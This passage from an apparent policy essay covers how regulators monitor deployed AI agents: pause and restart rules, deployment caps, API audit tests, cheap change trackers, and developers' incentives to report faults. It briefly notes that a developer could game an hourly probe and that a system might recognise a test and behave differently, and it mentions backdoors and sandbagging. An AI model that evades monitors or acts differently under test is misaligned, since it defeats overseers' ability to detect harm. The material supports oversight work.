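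The rule should first set the posterior at which the agent may resume, well below the level that triggered the pause. If the regulator pauses the agent at 20% and lets it resume at 19%, the next flag will raise the posterior to about 50% and force another pause. If the regulator instead requires 2%, a single test that never raises a false alarm can clear the agent only if it misses no more than about 8% of real shifts. If the test misses 30%, it would lower the posterior from 20% to only 7%, which is still above the 5.4% at which the posterior settles after a long run of clean daily checks.

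The regulator can gather this evidence quickly because a paused agent can't shift while it is off. Fifteen clean results on the daily check would lower the posterior from 20% to just under 2%, and the regulator could run all fifteen checks in one afternoon. Each check must use different requests, though, or the checks will mostly repeat the first result. If users' requests may have caused the shift, the checks should also replay real requests from the weeks before the pause.

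Only the developer has those requests, so it will have to supply much of the evidence, but it shouldn't choose the sample or grade the results. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults). Their list includes a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it. They set an extremely high standard for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, but they don't specify what a company must prove in ordinary cases.

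If the developer repairs the agent by retraining it during the pause, the evidence becomes harder to judge. The old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new version, and the repair may have introduced another fault. The regulator should then start from the probability that an update of this kind causes harm, rather than from zero. It could also let a few branches resume before the others.

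Clinical trials offer a working example of how to pause and restart. During the Covid-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials after participants fell ill. O'Brien and colleagues describe how an independent safety board investigates such a case and recommends that the trial restart, stay stopped or restart slowly with more testing. Regulators then review the recommendation. Everyone knows who has to be convinced, though the process can be slow. AstraZeneca needed the approval of regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

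The restart rule must also cover the case where no adequate evidence arrives. If the pause expires after three days, the agent resumes even though a fault is as probable as it was when the agent was stopped, and a developer with unfavourable evidence gains by withholding it. A safer default is to continue the pause until a fixed date and then remove the agent, unless independent tests have cleared it or the developer has accepted a restriction that deals with the suspected fault. The developer then loses money by delaying the evidence. Service contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime can undermine this rule by putting pressure on the developer to restart the agent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including exceptions for emergencies in these contracts.

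### Limits set in advance

These rules all depend on the monitor learning something useful every day. If it learns slowly, it may do better to limit how far a system can spread before anyone knows whether the system is safe.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a firm that expands a new technology step by step. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Both the firm and its regulator learn as the technology spreads, but the firm learns at least as much, and possibly far more. The firm is also more willing to take risks than the regulator, for example because other people would bear most of the harm. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each further step, and adjust its policy as it learns. It wants the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm may be learning in private.

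The best policy is a hard cap on deployment, with no tax on expansion below it. The cap is the level at which the regulator would stop expanding if it controlled the deployment itself and had only its own information. It rises and falls with the regulator's optimism.

The proof compares the cap with direct control. No policy can guarantee a better outcome than direct control, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap guarantees an outcome at least as good. The firm is less cautious than the regulator, so if it stops before the cap, it has seen news bad enough that the regulator would have wanted to stop too. Otherwise, deployment ends at the cap, which is where the regulator would have ended it.

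A tax gives no such guarantee, because a sufficiently optimistic firm will pay it and carry on. Suppose the firm is willing to expand as long as it puts the chance of a hidden danger below 20%, while the regulator would accept no more than 5%. Each month without an accident lowers the firm's estimate slightly, from 19% to 18% and then to 17%, so the firm keeps expanding, even though each expansion is too risky by the regulator's standard. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern weak optimism and show that, without a hard cap, it can make the regulator's losses arbitrarily large. It arises naturally when the danger is a rare disaster, since every month without one looks like evidence of safety.

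The model's conclusions depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that deployment is irreversible. This fits published model weights well but not the prescription agent, which the regulator can switch off. The second is that the technology is harmful or beneficial from the start, so the model describes a built-in fault and has no change time. A system that stays below its cap can still change later. The cap would limit the damage, but the monitor would still need a stopping rule to detect the change.

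Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy from a two-period model in which release is reversible. In the first period, a developer can release its system to a limited group of users, and a larger group gives a better chance of learning how much harm the system does. In the second, the developer can expand the release or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than society about harm to third parties, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic.

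Taxes also fail here because of that hidden optimism. If the regulator charges the developer for actual damage after the event, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and takes too much risk. If the regulator instead charges in advance for the damage it expects, it can correct the decision on full release, but the developer may still run too large an experiment in the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide directly. The regulator either approves immediate release or requires a beta test with a set number of users, after which it permits full release or orders withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society.

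The size of the test matters because its users bear the risk. In the model, the chance of learning something is (users in the test / users needed for certainty) raised to a power between 0 and 1. If 100 pharmacies would settle the question for certain and the power is one half, a test in 25 pharmacies has a 50% chance of producing an answer. The model also assumes that both sides see the result, so a developer that could hide a bad one would undermine the second stage.

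One objection to both policies is that they hold back safe systems. In an earlier version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo discuss a firm that has privately found very good evidence of safety. The regulator would raise the cap if it could see that evidence. They reply that no tax or subsidy can reliably separate this firm from one that is only weakly optimistic, because both want to continue, and any policy loose enough to let the first continue can also let the second continue. They add that the cap can rise as the regulator itself learns. Guerreiro and colleagues can answer that their test lasts only one period, and that the regulator may skip it when the expected harm is low.

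The first reply is convincing only if the regulator cares mainly about the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, but defend using it here because it is both plausible and very bad. A regulator with good evidence about how developers learn might do better on average with a more flexible rule. Under the second reply, the benefits of a safe system depend on how fast the regulator learns, and an understaffed regulator may hold such a system at a low cap for years.

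For the prescription agent, a permanent cap would be a mistake. Harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of pharmacies, so limiting the agent to a tenth of them would cut its expected net value from 11 to about 1. A cap makes more sense if harm grows faster than the number of users, or if the regulator uses the small release to decide whether to allow a larger one.

Staged release sacrifices less benefit when the release is an update, because the old version can keep serving everyone else. Suppose an update improves the service by 5% but has a 10% chance of causing a harmful shift that takes 20 days to detect and does 10 units of harm a day. Releasing it everywhere causes an expected harm of 0.10 × 20 × 10 = 20 units. Releasing it to a tenth of the pharmacies for the first 20 days reduces that to 2, and delaying the improvement for the rest loses less than 1 unit of benefit.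 The reduction in harm is smaller if the regulator relies on complaints rather than its own test requests, because a tenth of the pharmacies will produce roughly a tenth of the complaints and the shift will take longer to detect.

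## What tests from outside can detect

Every stopping rule so far depends on the monitor's checks producing some evidence. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) asked how a regulator could get that evidence without the developer's help. Their regulator has certified a language model after a long evaluation and can now reach it only through its API, the interface other software uses to send the model requests and receive answers. The regulator wants to know whether the model still behaves as it did when it was certified, a problem they call *behavioural shift auditing*.

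### A test by betting

The audit needs a stream of prompts, the certified version's answers to them, and a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity rating. The regulator therefore has to collect those answers before the developer withdraws the certified version. The audit then tests the hypothesis that the distance between the two versions' score distributions is no more than a tolerance, ε. Any change counts as a violation if ε is zero, while a larger ε allows for harmless variation.

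The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets, prompt after prompt, that it can tell the two versions apart. A small neural network, φ, sets the bets. It trains only on earlier prompts, so it can't profit from hindsight. After each prompt,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(certified version's score) − φ(current version's score)) / e^ε

If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever bets the auditor makes. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if they check the result after every prompt for years. Ordinary tests don't keep the overall rate at 5% when they are repeated. A regulator that ran a standard 5% test on fresh data every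 week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Suppose the certified prescription agent approved 5% of unsafe test requests and the current one approves 20%. The regulator sets the tolerance to zero and stakes half its wealth whenever exactly one version approves a request. Its wealth grows by half if the current version approved the request and halves if the certified version did. If the agent's behaviour had not changed, these two outcomes would be equally likely and the bet would be fair. With the change, the regulator wins on 19% of requests and loses on 4%, so its wealth reaches 20 after about 60 requests.

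Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned away the safety training, saved ten altered versions of each model, and scored the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 samples per run, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. The false positive rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself. A regulator that sends 200 requests a week would need ten weeks to collect 2,000 samples.

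To choose a tolerance, the researchers measured the difference between a model's scores under two sampling settings and counted any larger difference as a change. With this strict tolerance and 4,000 samples, the test always detected five models that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic of the five had been trained on tasks such as describing code and recognising stereotypes, yet it was more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. A developer's description of an update is therefore a poor guide to its side effects.

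The translation experiment needed far fewer samples. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at the difference that better prompting alone makes to Llama 3, then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a specialised multilingual model. The test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. The alarm was correct, but the change it detected was an improvement, because Aya-23 translated much better than Llama 3.

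A positive result at the 5% level also doesn't mean that the probability of a change is 95%. If the regulator initially put that probability at 1% and treats the wealth of 20 as a likelihood ratio, it should raise the probability to about 17%. This just meets the threshold for halting in the running example, and only if every change is harmful.

The test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter the behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. It also needs a scoring function, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory one for deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

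### Cheaper ways to notice a change

A monitor that only needs to know whether a model has changed can find out very cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. Some APIs also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to change these numbers whatever the prompt is.

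The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in varying batches and on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average several replies from each of two periods and measure the distance between the averages. They then randomly shuffle the replies between the periods many times. If the shuffled data rarely produce a distance that large, they conclude that something has changed.

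The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was much harder for every method to detect. Across all the alterations, an altered model gave a larger distance than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67% for a comparison of longer replies. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with this method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies.

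Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody confirmed any of them. When Chauvin's team asked about some of the earlier ones, two providers refused to share details and two didn't reply.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without them. It uses the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At temperature zero the model picks the most likely token, so most prompts give the same reply every time, even after a small change to the model.

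The exceptions are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. The model sometimes gives one reply and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie and make one of them disappear. The team proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied prompts and falls to zero for the rest. To find tied prompts, they send random short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

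Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. In the laboratory, this was about as accurate as log-probability tracking and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method was slightly less accurate and cost $67 a year. On 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days, the new method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

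These trackers compare an endpoint with its own past, so the monitor has to start collecting data before the shift. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking which model a reseller is serving, leaves such trackers out of its comparisons because a stable history is hard to collect from resellers. Tied prompts also differ between models, so the monitor has to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. The system accumulates evidence in much the same way as the betting test.

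A developer could also recognise a prompt of "x" sent every hour and keep answering it as before. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistencies might show up elsewhere and getting caught would harm the developer's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a company from hiding a cheaper model, but it is less reassuring if the hidden model is dangerous.

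### From a change to a harm

None of these trackers can establish that a model has become harmful. A new chip, a security fix and a compressed model can all set off the same alarm. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The trackers can also miss harm that comes from a change in users' requests, as with the shared opioid phrasing, because the agent's reply to "x" stays the same.

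A change alarm still gives the regulator a reason to raise the hazard rate. Suppose one change in ten is harmful, and the regulator's posterior has settled at 5.4% after a long run of clean daily checks. An alarm raises the posterior to about 15%, just under the 16.8% threshold for a halt. A flag from that day's check would then raise it to about 41%, compared with 21% without the alarm. The regulator can therefore use the cheap tracker to decide when to spend money on a test for harm.

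Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for harmful shifts. They argued that a monitor should ignore shifts that leave performance intact, and showed that how a shift looks does not reliably indicate whether it is harmful. In one experiment, they corrupted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digit within the image looks harmless to a person, but it was the only corruption they compared that consistently reduced accuracy.

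Their method tracks the *risk*, which is the average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prescription agent, the loss could be 1 for an unsafe approval and 0 for any other decision. Before deployment, the monitor measures the risk on a labelled sample and calculates an upper bound, U₀, that the original risk probably doesn't exceed. After deployment, it calculates a lower bound, Lₜ, on the current risk and updates it with each new labelled case. It raises an alarm when

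Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the increase that the monitor is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is *anytime-valid*, which means that its error probability covers all moments at once. If U₀ has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low and Lₜ has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about the form of the shift.

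In one simulation with 1,000 labelled cases, the upper bound on the risk was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. Suppose the regulator has the same margin, measured a 5% rate of unsafe approvals before launch, and tolerates a rise of 5 points. It then raises the alarm only when it is confident that the current rate exceeds 12.5% (5 + 2.5 + 5). If the rate rose to 11%, it would have more than doubled, but the regulator would raise no alarm except by mistake.

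The delay can be more serious when the risk drifts over time, because the method then tracks the average risk since monitoring began, and a long good record hides a recent deterioration. If the agent's risk is 5% for a year and then rises to 20%, the average doesn't pass 10% until about six months after the rise, even if the regulator knows every rate exactly. If the rise comes after only 30 days at 5%, the average reaches 10% fifteen days later.

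Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy from Lorden's 1971 work. The monitor starts a new test every day, keeps the old ones running, and acts on the first alarm from any of them. This has a similar effect to the reset in CUSUM. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most 1/365, the average time to a false alarm is at least a year. The stricter limit means each test needs more evidence before it raises an alarm.

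### Getting by with few labels

Someone still has to label which approvals were unsafe, and a pharmacist's time is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer of these labels. A second AI model judges many cases, people judge a few, and the monitor uses the cases judged by both to correct for the AI's errors. The alarm condition is the same as before.

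Suppose the AI judge marks 12% of the unlabelled approvals as unsafe. On the cases that pharmacists also reviewed, it marks 10% as unsafe while the pharmacists mark 7%. The judge seems to overstate the risk by 3 points, so the monitor subtracts 3 from 12 and estimates 9%. This correction keeps the estimate right on average however bad the judge is, so the limit on false alarms still holds. A bad judge only adds noise and delays the alarm. The monitor can learn from past data how much weight to give the judge.

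Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small model that answered quiz and medical questions. Each time step supplied one case with a human label and 15 without. From step 200 they mixed in questions that the model couldn't answer, and the average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at around step 500, while the version that used only human labels did so at about step 530. A better judge helped more. The alarm came at step 528 on average with the weakest judge and a fixed weight, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and an adjustable weight.

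These alarms are slow. If each step were a day, the regulator would have waited about ten months from the start of the harder questions to the alarm at step 500. Averaging accounts for some of that delay, since the true average took 80 steps to pass the permitted level. The experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. The method saves labels, but a regulator that had to act within days would need more of them at each step.

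Tests that use no labels at all do worse. In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a method that used no human labels never raised the alarm during the test. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, found a similar weakness in a simulation using data on about 590,000 card transactions. His indicators always detected drift that altered the transactions' visible features, but missed drift that changed only which transactions were fraudulent. This is one simulation by an independent researcher, but the result agrees with theory, because a monitor can't detect a change that leaves all its data the same. For the prescription agent, a steady mix of requests doesn't show whether the approvals are safe, and the patients' outcomes may take months to arrive.

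### Rare harms

All of these tests work best when the harm is fairly common. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 requests, and the monitor sends n independent requests. The chance of never seeing it is 0.9999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the monitor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 requests. As a rule of thumb, the answer is three divided by the frequency. A regulator that sends 200 requests a week would need nearly three years. If the pharmacies send the agent 20,000 similar requests a day, patients would meanwhile face about two such errors every day. After one clean week of 200 requests, the regulator can only say with 95% confidence that the behaviour is rarer than about 1 in 67.

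Seeing the behaviour once doesn't establish a shift either. If it used to occur once in 100,000 requests, the regulator would already have had a 26% chance of seeing it at least once in the same 30,000. A tenfold increase would make at least one sighting only about 3.7 times as likely. The grading also has to be very accurate, because an AI judge that wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about 30 false reports alongside an average of three real ones at the higher rate.

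The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A regulator that repeats one wording 30,000 times may therefore learn little about the others. Trying different wordings can help a regulator find a fault, since one version of the request may fail often, but the regulator would still not know how often patients encounter the fault.

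A monitor can extrapolate from test queries to forecast a harmful behaviour before it appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones in a sample increase predictably with sample size. The paper uses this pattern to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The method is promising for a system that stays the same, but a forecast made before a change in the system may fail afterwards. A monitor that sees only text would also have to repeat each query many times to estimate a small probability. Access to the developer's logs would be a more direct way to find rare failures that have already happened.

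### What the endpoint leaves out

The version a monitor tests may differ from the one customers use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine provided dated or otherwise versioned model names, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model behind the API was the one in the company's safety evaluation. The study covers what the companies disclose, so it can't show how often the two models differ.

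Developers can also change a product without touching the model. They can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request), adjust a safety filter, connect new tools, or route some requests to another model. A company's chatbot may have different instructions from its API. Chauvin and colleagues recount that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. A monitor that queried xAI's API would probably have missed all three changes. For the prescription agent, the regulator should send its test requests through an ordinary pharmacy account.

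Even when a monitor tests the right endpoint, a fault may affect only some requests. The 2026 study of tied prompts mentions bugs in Anthropic's servers that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a fault raises the prescription agent's flag rate from 5% to 20% but affects only 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to 7.4%. The regulator's CUSUM score took about 70 days to detect a rise to 10%, so it would take longer to detect this smaller one.

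*SLICE* (2026) includes a method for estimating what share of requests an API passes to a cheaper model. It relies on language models being bad at producing random output, each in its own consistent way. For the two models in the study, a single reply was strong evidence of which model had produced it. But the researchers had first collected 28,000 replies from each model for each prompt, and a regulator may not know which substitute model to look for.

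Long tasks are the hardest to sample. The cheap trackers usually read only the first token of a reply, and Richter and colleagues scored single answers to single prompts. An agent that works for an hour with a pharmacy's records may go wrong only after dozens of steps, and a realistic test needs a copy of those records and of the agent's tools. If 3% of long sessions drift, 99 test sessions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. If one session in 10,000 ends in serious harm, the regulator needs about 30,000 one-hour sessions for the same chance of seeing one, which would take more than three years on a single copy of the system. Even with a large sample, finding no problems is weaker evidence if the system can recognise a test and act differently during it.

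## What the developer's silence means and when it will report

Faults too rare for outside tests to catch may already be in the developer's logs, so the regulator of the prescription agent asks the developer to report any change for the worse. A month passes without a report. The agent may be fine, nobody may have searched the logs, or the company may have found a fault and decided not to report it. The regulator has to work out how much the silence should change its estimate of the probability that the agent has got worse.

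### Why silence should give the developer away

Economists have a well-known argument that silence can't hide anything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller who knows how many apples, from zero to 100, are in a box. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he discloses everything, a result economists call *unravelling*.

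The same thing could happen with the prescription agent. Suppose the developer can prove how many unsafe approvals the agent makes per 1,000 requests, and that every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average figure, 5, any developer with a figure from 0 to 4 will publish it. The regulator can then infer that a silent developer's figure is between 5 and 10, with an average of 7.5, so developers with 5, 6 or 7 publish too. By the same reasoning, developers with 8 publish next, followed by those with 9. Only a developer with 10, the worst possible figure, has no reason to publish.

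*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the general result with an argument about averages. Buyers can't end up undervaluing a product, because the seller could always correct them by disclosing everything. Rational buyers are right on average, so if they never undervalue a product, they can't overvalue one either.

The argument needs five premises, and some of them fit an AI developer badly:

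- *The developer can't lie.* Grossman assumes that anyone can check the seller's claims for free after the sale. Only someone with access to the logs can check a count of unsafe approvals.
- *Disclosure costs nothing in itself.* Publishing a count is cheap, but proving it may mean handing over patients' records or trade secrets.
- *The developer wants to look as safe as possible.* This is nearly always true.
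- *The regulator assumes the worst that is consistent with the report.* Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism". A regulator that must defend its halts in court may find it hard to act on an inference from silence.
- *The regulator knows that the developer has the information.* Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The regulator doesn't know whether anyone has counted the unsafe approvals.

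Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model must be able to verify even the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He also finds that when the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's facts, the seller picks the most favourable ones. A regulator with time to read only ten of the developer's hundred internal test results should therefore expect to see the ten most favourable, and assume that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten.

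### When the developer may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the last premise on the list. He wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises his model, a manager may have no evidence, and one who has some can pretend to have none. A manager who has none can't prove it, so the unravelling stops.

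In the prescription example, suppose that half of all developers have never measured their rate of unsafe approvals. The regulator can't tell them from developers that have measured it and are hiding the result. By the same reasoning as before, developers with a figure of 5 or less publish it, while those with 6 or more stay silent. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 5.9, which benefits a developer with a figure of 10 and harms those that don't know their figure.

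Real developers can plausibly claim ignorance, because even a company that looks for incidents can miss some. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by AI systems, Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents, and its offline monitoring doesn't cover all internal use. A company that has never run such a scan can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

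Dye also considered only information whose release doesn't change the firm's earnings. A report that the prescription agent's behaviour has changed will probably lead to a halt, so the developer has a reason to stay silent that the managers in Dye's model lacked.

### How much to read into silence

Let p be the regulator's posterior before it considers the silence. Let k be the probability that the developer would have noticed a shift by now if there had been one, and r the probability that it would report a shift it had noticed. If developers never report shifts that haven't happened, silence is certain when there has been no shift and has probability 1 − kr when there has. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 − kr, and Bayes' rule gives

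posterior after silence = p(1 − kr) / (1 − pkr)

The effect on a posterior of 20% would be:

| Chance that the developer would have noticed (k) | Would always report (r = 1) | Would report half the time (r = 0.5) | Would never report (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 75% | 5.9% | 13.5% | 20% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 18.4% | 20% |

If the developer would never report a shift, the monitor learns nothing from its silence, however closely the developer watches the agent. Silence from a developer that notices three-quarters of shifts can bring the monitor's posterior probability of a shift below the 16.8% shutdown threshold, but only if the developer would report a shift it noticed with a probability of at least about a quarter.

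Thirty silent days aren't thirty separate pieces of evidence, because a developer that hides a shift on Monday will probably hide it on Tuesday too. If the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer always conceals shifts, and k is 75%, one silent day has a likelihood ratio of 0.625. A regulator that applied this ratio separately to each of ten silent days would lower its probability of a shift from 20% to about 0.2%. The correct figure can't fall below 11.1% however long the silence lasts, unless the regulator learns something new about the developer's honesty.

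In Grossman's market, a seller's silence is bad news because an honest seller with a full box would say so. Here, the developer is required to report only incidents, so an honest developer says nothing while all is well, and its silence is mildly good news.

A regulator can change this by requiring the developer to file a regular clean statement, for example that it searched last week's logs and found no more than two unsafe approvals per 1,000. Suppose the developer files such a statement in 90% of good weeks and never files a false one. After a shift, it admits the problem 40% of the time and otherwise files nothing. A missing statement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and raises the probability of a shift from 20% to 60%. The developer could still lie, but a false signed statement is easier to prove and punish than silence.

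### When reporting pays

Whether the developer reports depends partly on money. Suppose it has noticed a shift that would take the regulator D days to detect from outside. If the developer conceals the shift, it keeps earning v a day until the regulator halts the agent anyway. With probability q, someone later shows what it knew, and it pays F. If it reports, the regulator halts the agent at once and the developer pays L, a penalty for the event itself. Reporting is at least as good for the developer when

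qF ≥ vD + L

For example, suppose profit is 5 a day (in thousands of dollars, say), the delay is 42 days, as the first-order formula gives, the chance of exposure is one half, and there is no penalty for the event. Concealment then earns 5 × 42 = 210, so F must be at least 420. A penalty of 50 for the reported event would raise the minimum to 520.

The required penalty F depends heavily on how good the outside tests are. With the exact delay of about 20 days instead of 42, F need only be 200. For the smaller shift that took about 70 days to detect, F must be 700. If the developer can pay no more than 300, q must be at least 70%.

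A mild response to reports also lowers the penalty needed to get the developer to report. Suppose the regulator pauses the agent for five days after a report, lets the developer repair it, and then lets it resume. Concealing the fault then saves the developer only five days' profit over the same period, or 25, so a penalty of 50 is enough. A regulator that shuts down every agent whose developer reports a fault needs a penalty more than eight times as large.

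The condition also limits how far the regulator can trust the developer's silence. If the regulator relaxes because it has heard nothing, it takes longer to halt the agent, so D rises and the developer gains more by concealing the change. A penalty of 420 that was just enough to deter concealment at 42 days would be too small at 50.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement and found two advantages. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who report themselves. Those who report also face less risk, because they pay a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. A firm with a 50% chance of paying 420 should be willing to pay a certain 210 instead, so the regulator can offer that reduced penalty without weakening deterrence.

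The prescription developer would need a larger discount, since reporting also stops its income. The penalty for a reported shift can be at most qF − vD, which is zero at F = 420 and 90 at F = 600. A regulator that wants to punish the shift itself, perhaps because the developer was careless, must therefore make concealment considerably more expensive.

Raising the penalty doesn't always produce more disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) recounts a 2017 model by Dye in which higher damages for hiding what a seller knows about an asset's value can lead the seller to disclose less. The usual explanation is that damages insure buyers, who will then pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state doesn't have this effect, but a developer's promise to compensate pharmacies might, because it would give them less reason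 to stop using an agent they were unsure about.

The same review describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which exposure also damages the firm's reputation. In this model, the firm discloses good news and very bad news but hides anything in between. If AI developers behave similarly, a regulator would hear about a series of deaths but not about forty unsafe approvals that had not yet hurt anyone.

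### Inspections and reports over time

*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) explains how a regulator that deals with the same developer for years can use repeated inspections to keep the developer's reports honest. Its opening example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had increasingly trusted manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work.

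In their model, a firm is either compliant or non-compliant at each moment. Shocks arrive at random, and each one redraws the firm's state. A firm that makes full effort is compliant after a shock with a probability below 1, so it still lapses sometimes, and a later shock may restore its compliance. The firm always sees its own state and reports it to the regulator. The regulator never sees the firm's effort, and sees its state only by paying for an inspection. Suppose shocks arrive every ten days on average and a firm that makes full effort is compliant after 90% of them. When compliant, it lapses at a rate of 1% a day, like the agent in the running example, and each lapse lasts about 11 days on average.

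The best arrangement that Achim and Knoepfle find for the regulator has two phases. While the firm reports compliance, it pays nothing and the regulator inspects it at fixed intervals. If an inspection finds a hidden lapse, the firm receives the heaviest possible sanction. When the firm reports a lapse, it pays a lump sum and then a steady daily fine, and the regulator suspends inspections until the firm reports that it is compliant again. Inspections are unnecessary in this phase because no firm would falsely admit to a lapse and pay the fines.

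The lump sum is zero just after an inspection and rises until the next one. Without this discount for early reports, a firm that lapsed soon after an inspection might say nothing and hope to recover before the next. According to Achim and Knoepfle, the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-policing programme works similarly: firms that disclose violations early get lower penalties and no inspections until they have restored compliance. Firms have used that programme mostly to disclose violations that were minor compared with those the agency's inspectors found.

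Suppose careful work costs the firm 1 a day, the firm discounts the future by 0.1% a day, and the heaviest sanction is 1,234, which is 10% above the minimum needed for any such scheme to work. Under Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, the regulator should inspect after about 11 days of reported compliance. The lump sum for reporting a lapse rises from zero to about 22 over those 11 days, and the daily fine is about 1.2. If the heaviest sanction is twice the minimum, the interval grows to about 33 days.

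The predictable timetable follows from the assumption that the regulator can't commit itself in advance, even though surprise inspections might seem more frightening. If the firm always tells the truth, an inspection only confirms what the regulator already knows, so the regulator is tempted to skip it and save the money. Random timing would hide a skipped inspection from the firm, but with a fixed timetable the firm notices the first one missed, concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort.

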